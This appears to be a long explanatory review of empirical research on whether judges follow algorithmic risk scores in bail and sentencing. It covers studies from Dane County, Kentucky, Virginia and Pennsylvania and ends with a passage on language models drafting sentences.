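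The less accurate judges generally weren't accepting more misconduct in return for smaller racial disparities. About a third of judges treated white and non-white defendants of equal risk more alike than the algorithm did, and these tended to be the more accurate judges.

Other reasons for overruling a score are harder to rule out. A judge might release a single mother despite a high score because of what jail would do to her children. The law doesn't allow this, and the study would count her release as an error if she then missed court, but the judge would not have made a mistake in prediction. The researchers looked for such reasons by analysing defendants separately by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The researchers did not do a similar analysis for family circumstances.

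Judges may also follow a risk score to protect their own careers. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, by the same three economists, finds that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain in the period just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Presumably the judges followed the tool more often because they had more to lose from releasing someone it had labelled dangerous, not because they had come to trust its predictions.

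### How much depends on the people in jail?

The results also depend on what jailed defendants would have done if released. If the analysis made no use of judge assignment, the data would be compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. The 0% figure assumes that every jailed defendant would have committed misconduct, and the 98% figure assumes that none would have. The 90% figure therefore depends heavily on the line through the 62 judges.

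That line does not have to extend far, because some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. To test it, the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge at each score, then assumed the worst case for the algorithm for everyone beyond that point. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. This strongly supports the result if strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers compared the defendants' characteristics in their data and found no imbalance after accounting for the time and shift of the arrest.

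Rearrest is weaker evidence because it partly reflects where police patrol. Suppose a judge discounts a defendant's earlier arrests because they happened in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood. The tool predicts recorded arrests and the study measures success by them, so the judge's sensible correction would count as a mistake under both. The result that counts only missed court dates partly answers this objection, because courts record those without the police having to catch anyone.

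### Sixty-two judges in one city

Ten per cent of 62 judges is about six people. Given the margin of error, the true share who beat the algorithm could be anywhere from close to zero to more than a fifth. The figure also reflects one city's procedures. In a court where both lawyers argue the case and the judge questions the defendant, judges would have more information that the algorithm lacks, and could use it well or badly. A better tool would also be harder to beat. When the researchers replaced the city's points system with a machine-learning model like that of Kleinberg and colleagues, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95%.

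All of these studies use past records to estimate what would have happened under a different rule. None randomly showed judges a score in some cases and withheld it in others, as researchers did in Dane County. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that important gaps remain in our knowledge of how judges respond to such advice. But the results from New York and the mid-Atlantic city are similar. Most judges in these data would have had fewer released defendants miss court or commit crimes if they had followed an algorithm's ranking of defendants and chosen only how many to release.

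A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the tool would struggle to identify them. Even with more than three years of cases, the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show who belongs to the 10%, and neither experience nor legal training is a useful guide. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who got into trouble, and having the algorithm use the same facts that the better judges use. Dawes and colleagues gave the second piece of advice in 1993. Following it would leave judges with fewer good reasons to override.

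## Do recommendations improve bail decisions?

Court records can show that a judge predicts worse than an algorithm, but not what the same judge would have decided without seeing a score. To find out, Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison, gave its bail officials the PSA in only half of their cases. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) call this the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions, although experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier.

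### A printout in every second case

The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases only, court staff gave a printout to both lawyers and to the commissioner, the judicial officer who sets bail. The printout showed the three PSA scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation. For up to two years, researchers tracked missed court dates, new arrests, new arrests for violence and days in jail before the case ended.

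*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that one commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the overwhelming majority of the hearings. The trial therefore covers many defendants but is close to a study of a single decision-maker. Hearings usually lasted three to seven minutes. With or without the printout, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and heard from both lawyers. The defence lawyer could mention a job or family nearby, so the car thief's lawyer could have brought up his sister's offer of a room.

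Random assignment was important because the county was making other changes too. It had cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48, and it began texting defendants reminders of their court dates. Comparing the years before and after the PSA would have combined the effects of all these changes. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* describes this problem in North Carolina, where release conditions changed most at a first hearing held before judges could see the PSA report. The scores themselves can therefore have had only a small effect.

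### More agreement, but no detectable gain in accuracy

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's early data. In the 943 cases where the commissioner had no printout, the decision matched the PSA's recommendation 659 times (69.9%). Of these matching decisions, 510 were for a signature bond and 149 were for cash bail. In 195 cases the commissioner gave a signature bond although the PSA recommended cash bail, and in the other 89 the commissioner required cash bail although the PSA recommended a signature bond.

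With the printout, the commissioner's decision matched the recommendation in 716 of 948 cases, or 75.5%. Both favoured a signature bond in 543 cases and cash bail in 173. Lenient overrides fell to 162 and strict ones to 70. Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The printout changed which defendants had to pay, but the commissioner required cash bail in about a quarter of cases in both groups.

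Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of wrong decision to find out whether the commissioner chose better. A false negative is a signature bond for someone whom police then arrest again. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Because of selective labels, the court can count false negatives but not false positives.

Random assignment solves part of this problem. The table uses counts that Imai, Jiang and colleagues published from a slightly earlier version of the same data.

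| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, arrested again | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, not arrested again | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

False negatives fell by 1.1 percentage points (first row). For false positives, let T be the share of all defendants who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. T is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because defendants were assigned to them by case number. Of these people, those who received signature bonds appear in the second row, and those who had to post cash are the false positives. False positives therefore made up T − 52.4% of the first group and T − 53.1% of the second, a fall of 0.7 points if T is the same in both.

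The two kinds of error together fell by about 1.7 points. The margin of error for this simple comparison is roughly 7 points either way, so the fall could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' characteristics and also found no statistically significant change in either kind of error. The early data make a very large improvement unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one.

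The calculation assumes that the printout affected defendants only through the bail decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues say that the trial's design guarantees this, but Greiner and colleagues report two details that raise doubts. The commissioner usually mentioned the PSA in front of the defendant when announcing the decision. And when the commissioner referred someone for supervision without specifying a level, staff used the level on the printout if there was one and otherwise used their own judgement. If closer supervision kept some people out of trouble, this would wrongly appear in the table as an effect of the choice between a signature bond and cash bail.

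### The final results

The results from the full data were much the same. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the printout moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, the car thief's score, 58% received signature bonds without the printout and 45% with it. Most of that drop was matched by an increase in cash bail of $500 or less.

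These changes had no measurable effect on outcomes. Police made a new arrest in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% of cases without it. The two groups also did not differ significantly in arrests for violence, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. The first is that the PSA did not predict well in Dane County, where people with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. The second is that bail changed few people's behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would get into trouble on one kind of bond but not on another.

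If the second explanation is right, even an excellent tool would have had little effect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 defendants would behave differently if their bail decision changed, and the printout changes the decision for 60 of the 1,000. If those 60 are no more likely than anyone else to be among the 50, only about three of them will behave differently, which is too few for a trial of this size to detect.

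Hanson had expected the PSA to help much more. Shortly before the trial ended, he told the researchers that it was the best tool he had and that it improved his decisions. When they asked how he would react if it had no effect on outcomes, he said he would be "astonished". His confidence is understandable, since a commissioner rarely learns how a case would have gone without the PSA.

He may have been right about one benefit. In the first year's data, the types and amounts of bail varied less with the printout than without it. Similar defendants may therefore have been treated more alike, which has some value even if the decisions were no more accurate.

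A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff in Dane County would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* summarises the disappointing findings but still describes the PSA as a tool that commissioners may use.

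### Would the PSA have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the PSA alone made the decision, so researchers must work out how well it would have done from the cases in which it disagreed with the commissioner. Cases in which they agreed can't be used to compare them, because both were right or both were wrong. When the PSA recommended cash bail and the commissioner gave a signature bond, researchers can tell from the defendant's later record which was right.

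In 89 cases without a printout, the PSA recommended a signature bond but the commissioner required cash, so we don't know whether those people would have gotten into trouble on a signature bond. The PSA was right every time if none of them would have, and the commissioner was right every time if all of them would have. Based only on the cases without a printout, the PSA's error rate relative to the commissioner's is uncertain by 9.4 points in each direction. The cases with a printout narrow the range because they include similar people who did receive signature bonds. They can't reduce it to a single figure, so Ben-Michael and colleagues report only upper and lower bounds.

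Even with this uncertainty, following the PSA would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the commissioner's decisions did. There was no clear difference in false negatives, where someone released on a signature bond is arrested again. The data clearly favour the commissioner if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio, the comparison is inconclusive, even if unnecessary cash bail is only a hundredth as bad as a false negative.

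This seems to contradict the studies by Kleinberg and by Angelova, in which algorithms did better than most judges. The most important difference is that those studies compared judges and algorithms at the same release rate, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as the county had set them. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the commissioner required it in 25%.

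A stricter rule can easily do worse on this measure because police did not rearrest most defendants. Suppose police rearrested 40% of the 195 people to whom the commissioner gave signature bonds against the PSA's advice. Following the advice would have corrected 78 decisions and made 117 correct decisions wrong. The county could reduce this problem by changing the threshold for cash bail, without changing the scores.

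The tool and the decision also differed. Kleinberg and colleagues built a machine-learning model, while Dane County used a points table that seems to have predicted poorly there. The commissioner was choosing between cash bail and a signature bond, which only partly determines who is jailed, because some people pay their bail and others stay in jail for unrelated reasons. The commissioner also heard both lawyers, whereas the judges in Angelova's study mostly decided from a report. Hanson may also have been better than most of those judges, like the 10% who beat their city's algorithm.

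*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second randomised trial of the PSA, covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. The judges decided from documents alone, without a hearing, and tended to be stricter than the tool. Without the PSA, they required cash bail in 52.7% of all cases when the tool would have recommended release without cash bail. With the PSA, the figure was 46.1%. Overall agreement with the tool rose from about 42% to 48%, almost the same increase as in Dane County, but in Utah the PSA made decisions more lenient.

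Whether that was an improvement depends on how much harm cash bail does to defendants and the public. The greater the harm, the more the results favour showing judges the PSA, though for many combinations of harms Imai and colleagues find neither option clearly better. They also argue that judges need to know how bail would change a defendant's risk, which a risk score doesn't estimate. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of a new arrest if released without bail. Cash bail would lower the first defendant's risk to 10% and leave the second's at 30%. Both would get the same risk score, but the judge has a reason to require cash only from the first. The researchers propose "triage scores" that would estimate the outcome of each possible decision, but they have not yet built one for courts to use.

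### Using part of the printout

Hanson looked first at the printout's failure-to-appear score and any recent missed court dates, then at whether the defendant had another case pending, then at the new-arrest score. He paid little attention to the violence flag, which he thought too crude. The system's definition of a violent crime covered offences described with words such as "shove" but, he said, left out firing a gun into a building. He also doubted the recommendation, which he suspected came from a debate about local standards that people had too little time to prepare for.

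Nicholas McNamara, a judge who reviewed bail later in some cases, also used the printout selectively. He used the two main scores and the records behind them, but largely ignored the recommendation and the violence flag because he did not know how the flag worked. Few of his colleagues consulted the printout.

Selective use like this makes the trial harder to interpret. Hanson said that as he got to know the PSA, he got better at guessing its output in cases without a printout. If he acted on those guesses, the two groups became more alike and the trial understated the tool's effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how different biases among judges would change the estimated effect of such a tool.

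A recommendation may matter most when the facts leave the decision evenly balanced. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases, one involving an attack on his fiancée. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the defence for a signature bond. The official called it "a close call", followed the PSA and ordered a signature bond. The official may have learned something from the score, or may just have wanted a tie-breaker. The trial can't separate these effects, because the printout always contained both scores and a recommendation.

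### Kentucky adds a recommendation to an existing score

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013. In June 2011, a new policy recommended that judges not require money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high, and the method of calculating it stayed the same.

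Albright compared the change in decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who received no such recommendation. Lenient decisions, those without money bail, rose by 50% in the first group relative to the second. When she compared only defendants just below and just above the high-risk cut-off, before and after the policy, the increase was about 40%.

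Some of this increase might not be due to the recommendation, because the policy also told judges to consider the risk level, which some may previously have ignored. To estimate how often judges already used the risk level, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. If decisions change sharply at that boundary, judges are using the risk level. She estimates that they used it in about 80% of cases before the policy. After accounting for the remaining cases, she concludes that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. If judges had been lenient in 50 of every 100 such cases, the recommendation would have raised that to between 65 and 70.

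As a second check, she looked at people facing misdemeanour charges who had no risk factors. A judge learns almost nothing new about them from a "low risk" label, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points. These results are good evidence that a recommendation can change judges' decisions without giving them new information. They do not establish whether the additional lenient decisions were good.

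### Protection from blame

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge. If a defendant commits a crime after a lenient decision, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the people who designed it.

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of misconduct if released without money bail, and for simplicity that money bail would prevent it. The judge puts the harm of requiring money bail at 2.5 units and the harm of misconduct at 10 units, including 4 for blame that would fall on the judge. Leniency then has an expected harm of 0.3 × 10 = 3 units, which is more than 2.5, so the judge requires money bail. If a recommendation of leniency reduces the blame from 4 units to 1, the expected harm falls to 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 units, and the judge chooses leniency even though the judge's estimate of the risk is still 30%.

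A judge who wants protection from blame may read the whole file, assess the risk accurately and still follow the recommendation. This differs from automation bias, and better training in how the tool fails might not change such a judge's decisions.

The Kentucky data fit the blame explanation but don't prove it, because Albright did not observe blame directly. Judges may have followed the recommendation because it was official policy, or because accepting a suggested action takes less effort than choosing one. Albright also cites theoretical work by McLaughlin and Spiess in which recommendations change what decision-makers want, rather than what they believe. The increase in obviously low-risk cases suggests that judges weren't only learning about risk, but it fits all the other explanations.

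Better evidence would come from cases in which the pressure on judges changes while the tool stays the same. One example is the finding that, just before an election, judges more often followed recommendations to detain. This finding also suggests that protection from blame can work against defendants. Leniency is safer for a judge when the tool recommends release, but riskier when it recommends detention, because the judge can then be blamed for ignoring a warning.

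## Do risk scores change the sentences judges give?

Bail judges in Kentucky became more lenient when a recommendation appeared beside a risk level they could already see. At sentencing, judges also weigh a recommendation against their views on deterrence, rehabilitation and what the offender deserves. The best evidence on how judges respond comes from Virginia, which *Judging Risk* identifies as the first state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines.

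Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac evaluated the Virginia system in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). Some of their estimates changed between the 2019 working paper and the published version. Many of the final figures are in the published version's online appendix (2023).

### A box on the cover sheet

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds, it also set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and a new sentencing commission designed a risk tool to select which ones. The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders and built a points table to predict a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. The table covers the offence, criminal record, age, sex, employment and marital status. Unlike the COMPAS formula, it is public, as *Assessing Risk*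 points out. Courts across the state began using it in July 2002.

The tool applies to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and for whom the guidelines recommend jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up the points. If the total is below a cutoff, which the commission first set to pick out the lowest-risk quarter, they tick a box on the cover sheet labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". For someone facing more than a year in prison, the alternative is probation or a shorter term in jail. For someone facing jail, it is probation or another sentence without confinement. The sheet does not give a probability of reoffending.

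Judges in Virginia may depart from the sentencing guidelines but must explain why in writing. If the diversion box is ticked, diversion also complies with the guidelines, so the judge can either divert the offender or impose the usual sentence without having to justify the choice. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) describes a 2004 appeal by a defendant named Brooks, whose risk score had lengthened his recommended sentence. The appeal court held that the trial judge had full discretion over whether to follow the recommendation, and did not examine how much the judge had relied on the score. *Va. Code Ann. § 19.2-11.14* (2026) now explicitly reserves sentencing decisions for the judicial officer rather than an AI tool.

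### Just below and just above the cutoff

Low-risk offenders would probably get shorter sentences than high-risk ones even without a score, because they usually have shorter criminal records. Stevenson and Doleac used regression discontinuity to isolate the effect of the box. Offenders one point below the cutoff are almost the same as those one point above it, but only those below get a ticked box. They fitted one line to the sentences of people below the cutoff and another to the sentences of people above it, then measured the gap between the lines at the cutoff. Any gap there is probably due to the box.

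Comparing defendants on either side of the cutoff would not work if officials had adjusted the points to get particular defendants under it, because the two groups would then differ in other ways too. Stevenson and Doleac found no jump at the cutoff in age, race, sex, criminal record or the sentence the guidelines recommended.

According to the working paper, people just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than people just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. The appendix gives the difference as 1.75 months, in a sample with an average sentence of 10.7 months. Given the margin of error, the difference could be anywhere from a few days to more than three months, so being above the cutoff clearly had some effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

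Judges followed the recommendation for an alternative punishment in only 44% of cases. This may be partly because some places had nowhere suitable to send people. Stevenson and Doleac cite research suggesting that judges divert low-risk offenders more often in counties that offer an alternative such as mental health treatment.

Prosecutors also help determine sentences. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and the two sides often agree on a sentence that the judge only has to approve. The score is available while they negotiate, so some of its apparent effect on judges may be an effect on prosecutors.

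### Before and after the score

The jump at the cutoff can't show whether Virginia locked up fewer people. A 6-point gap could mean that judges became more lenient with people whose box was ticked, harsher with those whose box was empty, or both.

To measure the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences in the two years before July 2002 with those in the two years after. Sentences might have changed anyway, so they subtracted the change among offenders the tool did not apply to. Suppose the share of eligible offenders who went to jail or prison fell from 80% to 77%, while the share of other offenders fell from 70% to 68%. They would attribute only one of the three percentage points to the score. This is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the score.

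The appendix gives these estimates from 64,675 cases. The ranges are 95% margins of error calculated from its standard errors.

| | Estimated effect of introducing the score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to jail or prison | +1.0 percentage point | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Average sentence | +0.2 months | −0.2 to +0.6 |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | +0.8 percentage points | −0.3 to +1.9 |

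None of these changes is clearly different from zero, but the ranges are narrow enough to make a large improvement unlikely. Stevenson and Doleac repeated the comparison over different periods and with different groups of ineligible offenders, and never found a fall in incarceration or sentence length. The working paper had reported a small but statistically significant rise in reoffending. In the final figures, that rise is significant when the three years are counted from release, but not from sentencing.

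If people with a ticked box got shorter sentences and the total did not fall, other people must have got longer ones. Virginia designed the tool only to reduce sentences, but judges apparently treated an empty box as a warning. The working paper estimates that sentences fell about 7% for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted risk and rose about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

### The opposite surprise in rape cases

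In 2001, Virginia introduced a separate risk score for sex offenders that could raise the top of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%, but could not lower it. Yet afterwards, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be in jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24%. In a later article, *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2023), Stevenson and Doleac report that sentences for sexual assault rose, as the state had intended.

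The researchers think a low score gave judges in rape cases some protection. Several judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. This explanation is much the same as Albright's for the Kentucky bail decisions and has the same weakness. The score did not include probabilities, however, so judges could not have learned from it that sex offenders as a group were less dangerous than they had thought.

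### Leniency towards young defendants

Incarceration in Virginia reduced reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac used the jump in incarceration at the nonviolent tool's cutoff to compare similar people who did and did not go to jail or prison. Those who went had fewer new convictions for up to seven years after sentencing. Imprisoning high-risk offenders in place of low-risk ones should therefore have reduced crime slightly. Crime didn't fall, perhaps partly because judges were lenient with young defendants.

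Age counts heavily in the nonviolent score. The 22-year-old car thief would get 13 points for being under 30, while five earlier terms in jail or prison would add only nine. Among people with the same guideline sentence, those under 23 were 15 percentage points less likely than older people to fall below the cutoff.

The risk score did lead to harsher sentences for young offenders. After its introduction, offenders under 23 became about 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older offenders, and their sentences grew by about 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the relative rise in incarceration would have been between 8 and 16 percentage points, depending on the sentences the simulation assigned above and below the cutoff. In practice, someone under 23 got a sentence about 23% shorter than an older person with the same risk score, guideline sentence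 and judge.

Stevenson and Doleac think it more likely that those judges accepted the higher risk, because they thought young offenders less to blame, than that they underestimated it. Some judges may not have realised how often young offenders reoffend, or may have expected a particular young man to grow out of it. But a judge who had only made that mistake could have learned from the score, which was on the worksheets behind the cover sheet.

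We can't tell from the sentencing data which explanation is right, because both lead to the same leniency. But if judges knowingly accept more risk from young people, studies that treat every release of a high-risk defendant as a mistake will overstate how badly judges predict. Stevenson and Doleac make this criticism of earlier bail studies. It applies less to Angelova and colleagues, who analysed age groups separately and still found that most judges did worse than the algorithm in each group.

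Youth is one of the best predictors of crime. If judges refuse to sentence people more harshly for being young, a risk score that depends on age can't reduce crime as much as it does in a simulation.

### Was the score worth following?

Another reason for the disappointing results is that the nonviolent score was not very accurate. Its AUC was 0.579, not far above the 0.5 of random scoring. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model with many more inputs, including race, and it reached only 0.591, so the design of the points table was not the problem. The tool had to rank people who were already alike, all nonviolent offenders with no violent convictions, and small differences between them are weak predictors of future behaviour.

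Following the recommendations would still have kept many more offenders out of confinement. In one simulation, every low-risk offender facing jail avoids confinement and every low-risk offender facing prison gets 12 months in jail. The share of eligible offenders locked up then falls by about 7 percentage points. It falls by 19 points if no low-risk offender is locked up at all. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that reoffending would have risen slightly, although that estimate assumes that people in jail would have behaved like released people with the same score. Virginia's legislature mainly wanted to free prison beds, so it might have accepted this tradeoff. The state's judges did not accept it, and the score's influence on them declined over time, according to the working paper.

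### A second study with better news

Yi-Jen Ho, Walid Jabr and Yining Zhang reached more favourable conclusions in *AI Enforcement* (2023), a study of over 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) summarises their results. A recommendation for an alternative punishment made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. It also shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average.

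Ho and colleagues' study and Stevenson and Doleac's mostly address different questions, although their results seem to conflict. Ho and colleagues' figures describe people who received a recommendation, and they fit the jump at the cutoff quite well. Stevenson and Doleac's overall estimates also include people who did not receive one. Suppose that, of 100 eligible offenders, judges send four fewer of the 40 low-risk ones to jail and four more of the other 60. Incarceration would fall clearly among the 40 but would not change across all 100.

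The studies disagree more seriously about reoffending. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces it, because 14% of low-risk offenders reoffended when the judge accepted the recommendation, compared with almost 26% when the judge chose incarceration instead. Kasavaraju's *Sentencing Fairness and Crime Prediction* cites the same research but gives the second figure as 17%, so the size of the gap is unclear.

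Even the larger gap would not prove that rejecting the recommendation caused more crime. Judges decided which low-risk offenders to lock up, and they may have chosen those who worried them for reasons the score left out. If so, that group would have reoffended more whatever the sentence, and the gap would be evidence that the judges had useful private information. Jail itself may also have made people more likely to reoffend, but Stevenson and Doleac's comparison of people near the cutoff suggests the opposite.

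### Who gets the benefit of a low score?

The Virginia score does not include race, but among people with the same guideline sentence, white offenders were 11 percentage points more likely than Black offenders to be classed as low risk. Earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the difference in scores. Critics object in particular to the use of employment and marital status, because nobody deserves punishment for being out of work or unmarried.

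Stevenson and Doleac found that the score did not clearly change the gap between Black and white offenders' sentences across the state. They estimate that Black offenders' sentences grew by 0.6 months relative to white offenders', but the margin of error runs from a fall of 0.2 months to a rise of 1.4, so an increase of a month is still possible. In the working paper, the gap did widen in the courts where judges responded most to the score.

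There is much clearer evidence that judges applied the score unequally. Black offenders got sentences about 12% longer than others with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. Ho and colleagues found that, among people the tool recommended for an alternative punishment, Black offenders were about 6% less likely to get one than similar white offenders, and their jail terms were a month longer. They also report that the tool reduced judges' usual leniency towards women.

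Ho and colleagues found no racial difference in alternative punishments among people without a recommendation, whereas Stevenson and Doleac say that Virginia's judges treated Black and white defendants differently before the score existed. Neither result is evidence that a neutral recommendation will produce neutral decisions. In Kentucky, Albright found that recommendations to be lenient widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed them more than others.

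*Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) uses 22,433 Virginia sentences by 206 judges to simulate tools designed to remain fair even when judges follow them selectively. The simulation assumes that judges would respond to a new tool exactly as they did to the old one, which is a strong assumption because Virginia judges' use of the old tool changed within a few years.

### "A non-thing" in Pennsylvania

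Pennsylvania's judges found their tool even less useful. It estimates the risk of a new conviction within three years of release, and it too was meant to reduce the prison population by helping to find candidates for alternative sentences. A researcher writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute interviewed 23 criminal judges and other court officials across the state and found that judges routinely ignored it. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". Some did not know that their courts were supposed to be using it.

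The interviews show that some judges have never looked at a score, so they have neither overridden it nor weighed it against other aims. Court data can easily miss this simple reason for small effects. But twenty-three interviews can't establish how often judges across a state follow a recommendation, and what judges say about a tool may differ from what they do with it. Virginia's judges also ignored most recommendations, yet the box still changed some of their sentences.

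Defence lawyers may be no keener. In a field experiment by Abrams and colleagues (2026), public defenders made little use of sentence predictions.

### Are the effects really modest?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance on them. The first conclusion fits the overall results from Virginia and the Dane County trial. It fits less well with the largest summary of the research, a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues, which they cite. The meta-analysis found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a risk tool than without one, and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower.

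If courts would lock up 50 of every 100 offenders without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.63 brings the number down to about 39. If 30 of 100 would reoffend, a ratio of 0.85 brings that down to about 27. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but the first would be a major success for any prison policy. The reductions are uncertain, though, because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Some of the reductions may be due to other reforms that courts made at the same time, as Dane County did. Lawson and colleagues' 2024 review of 21 articles found little evidence that the tools affect racial groups differently, but it also found few good studies.

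A modest average effect can also hide large effects on individual defendants that cancel out, as the longer and shorter sentences in Virginia did. It can hide differences between judges too. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that bail judges who usually follow recommendations release more than three times as many defendants as judges who rarely do, with no difference in reoffending. Some of the judges who usually follow recommendations may already be lenient and just agree with a lenient tool.

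There is less evidence on over-reliance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point to frequent overrides and to the score's declining influence in Virginia, and say this should calm fears of automation bias. Frequent overrides show that judges don't obey the tool in every case, but the same judges could still reject many good recommendations and accept some bad ones without checking, as people did in several of the medical experiments.

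The jump at Virginia's cutoff may be a sign that judges followed the box without considering the score itself. A one-point difference is almost no evidence of whether someone will reoffend, yet at the cutoff it changed sentences by nearly two months on average. Judges who considered the score would have had little reason to treat the two groups so differently. An innocent explanation is that the box let judges divert someone without writing a justification. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need cases in which the score was wrong for a reason the judge could have found, such as another man's conviction on the worksheet, and a count of how often judges found the error.

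## Can language models judge individual cases, and do courts rely on them?

Virginia's worksheet has no line for why an offender lost his job or who would look after his children if he went to prison. A language model can read the whole case file, including the probation officer's report and letters from the family. If the car thief's file includes a hospital record for the day he missed court, a model can discount that absence, which the PSA counts as 2 points.

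Unlike a score of 5, a decision drafted by the model also gives reasons. It can explain that the thief's youth lessens his blame and cite earlier cases to support a sentence of 18 months. A judge who would question a bare "18 months" may find the argument convincing. Stanford University (2026) describes a blind test in which 16 law professors made nearly 3,000 comparisons of answers to students' questions about contract law. They clearly preferred the AI's answers to those of other professors, and flagged the AI's far less often as potentially misleading or harmful. That is mostly evidence that the answers were good, but the same model would write a wrong answer just as fluently, so a judge could not recognise a wrong answer by its style.

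The reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer. Law professor Eric Posner made this point in an April 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He thinks judges' published reasons also differ from their real ones, and that models learn only the published ones. One way to test a model is to delete the hospital record from the file and ask again. If the draft gave the hospital stay as a reason but the sentence stays at 18 months without the record, the record probably made little difference.

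The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports a study which found that AI "judges" can be "very persuadable". A judge should be open to persuasion, but a model that responds to arguments may also respond to how skilfully they are written, which should not affect a defendant's sentence.

### Are models closer to the right sentence?

A University of Haifa study, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers used three kinds of prompt: a plain request for a sentence, a request with a few worked examples, and a request to reason step by step.

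The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. All the models were also closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges were. The researchers accept that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argue that a model that passes this test is closer to any plausible correct answer. They conclude that models with suitable prompts can sentence more accurately than judges.

Closeness to the average alone doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose five judges give 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years for the same crime, and a model always gives 7. The judges' average is 6 years. The model is 1 year from that average, while the judges are 2.4 years from it on average.

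| If the just sentence is | Judges' average error | Model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2.8 years | 3 years |
| 6 years | 2.4 years | 1 year |
| 9 years | 3.4 years | 2 years |

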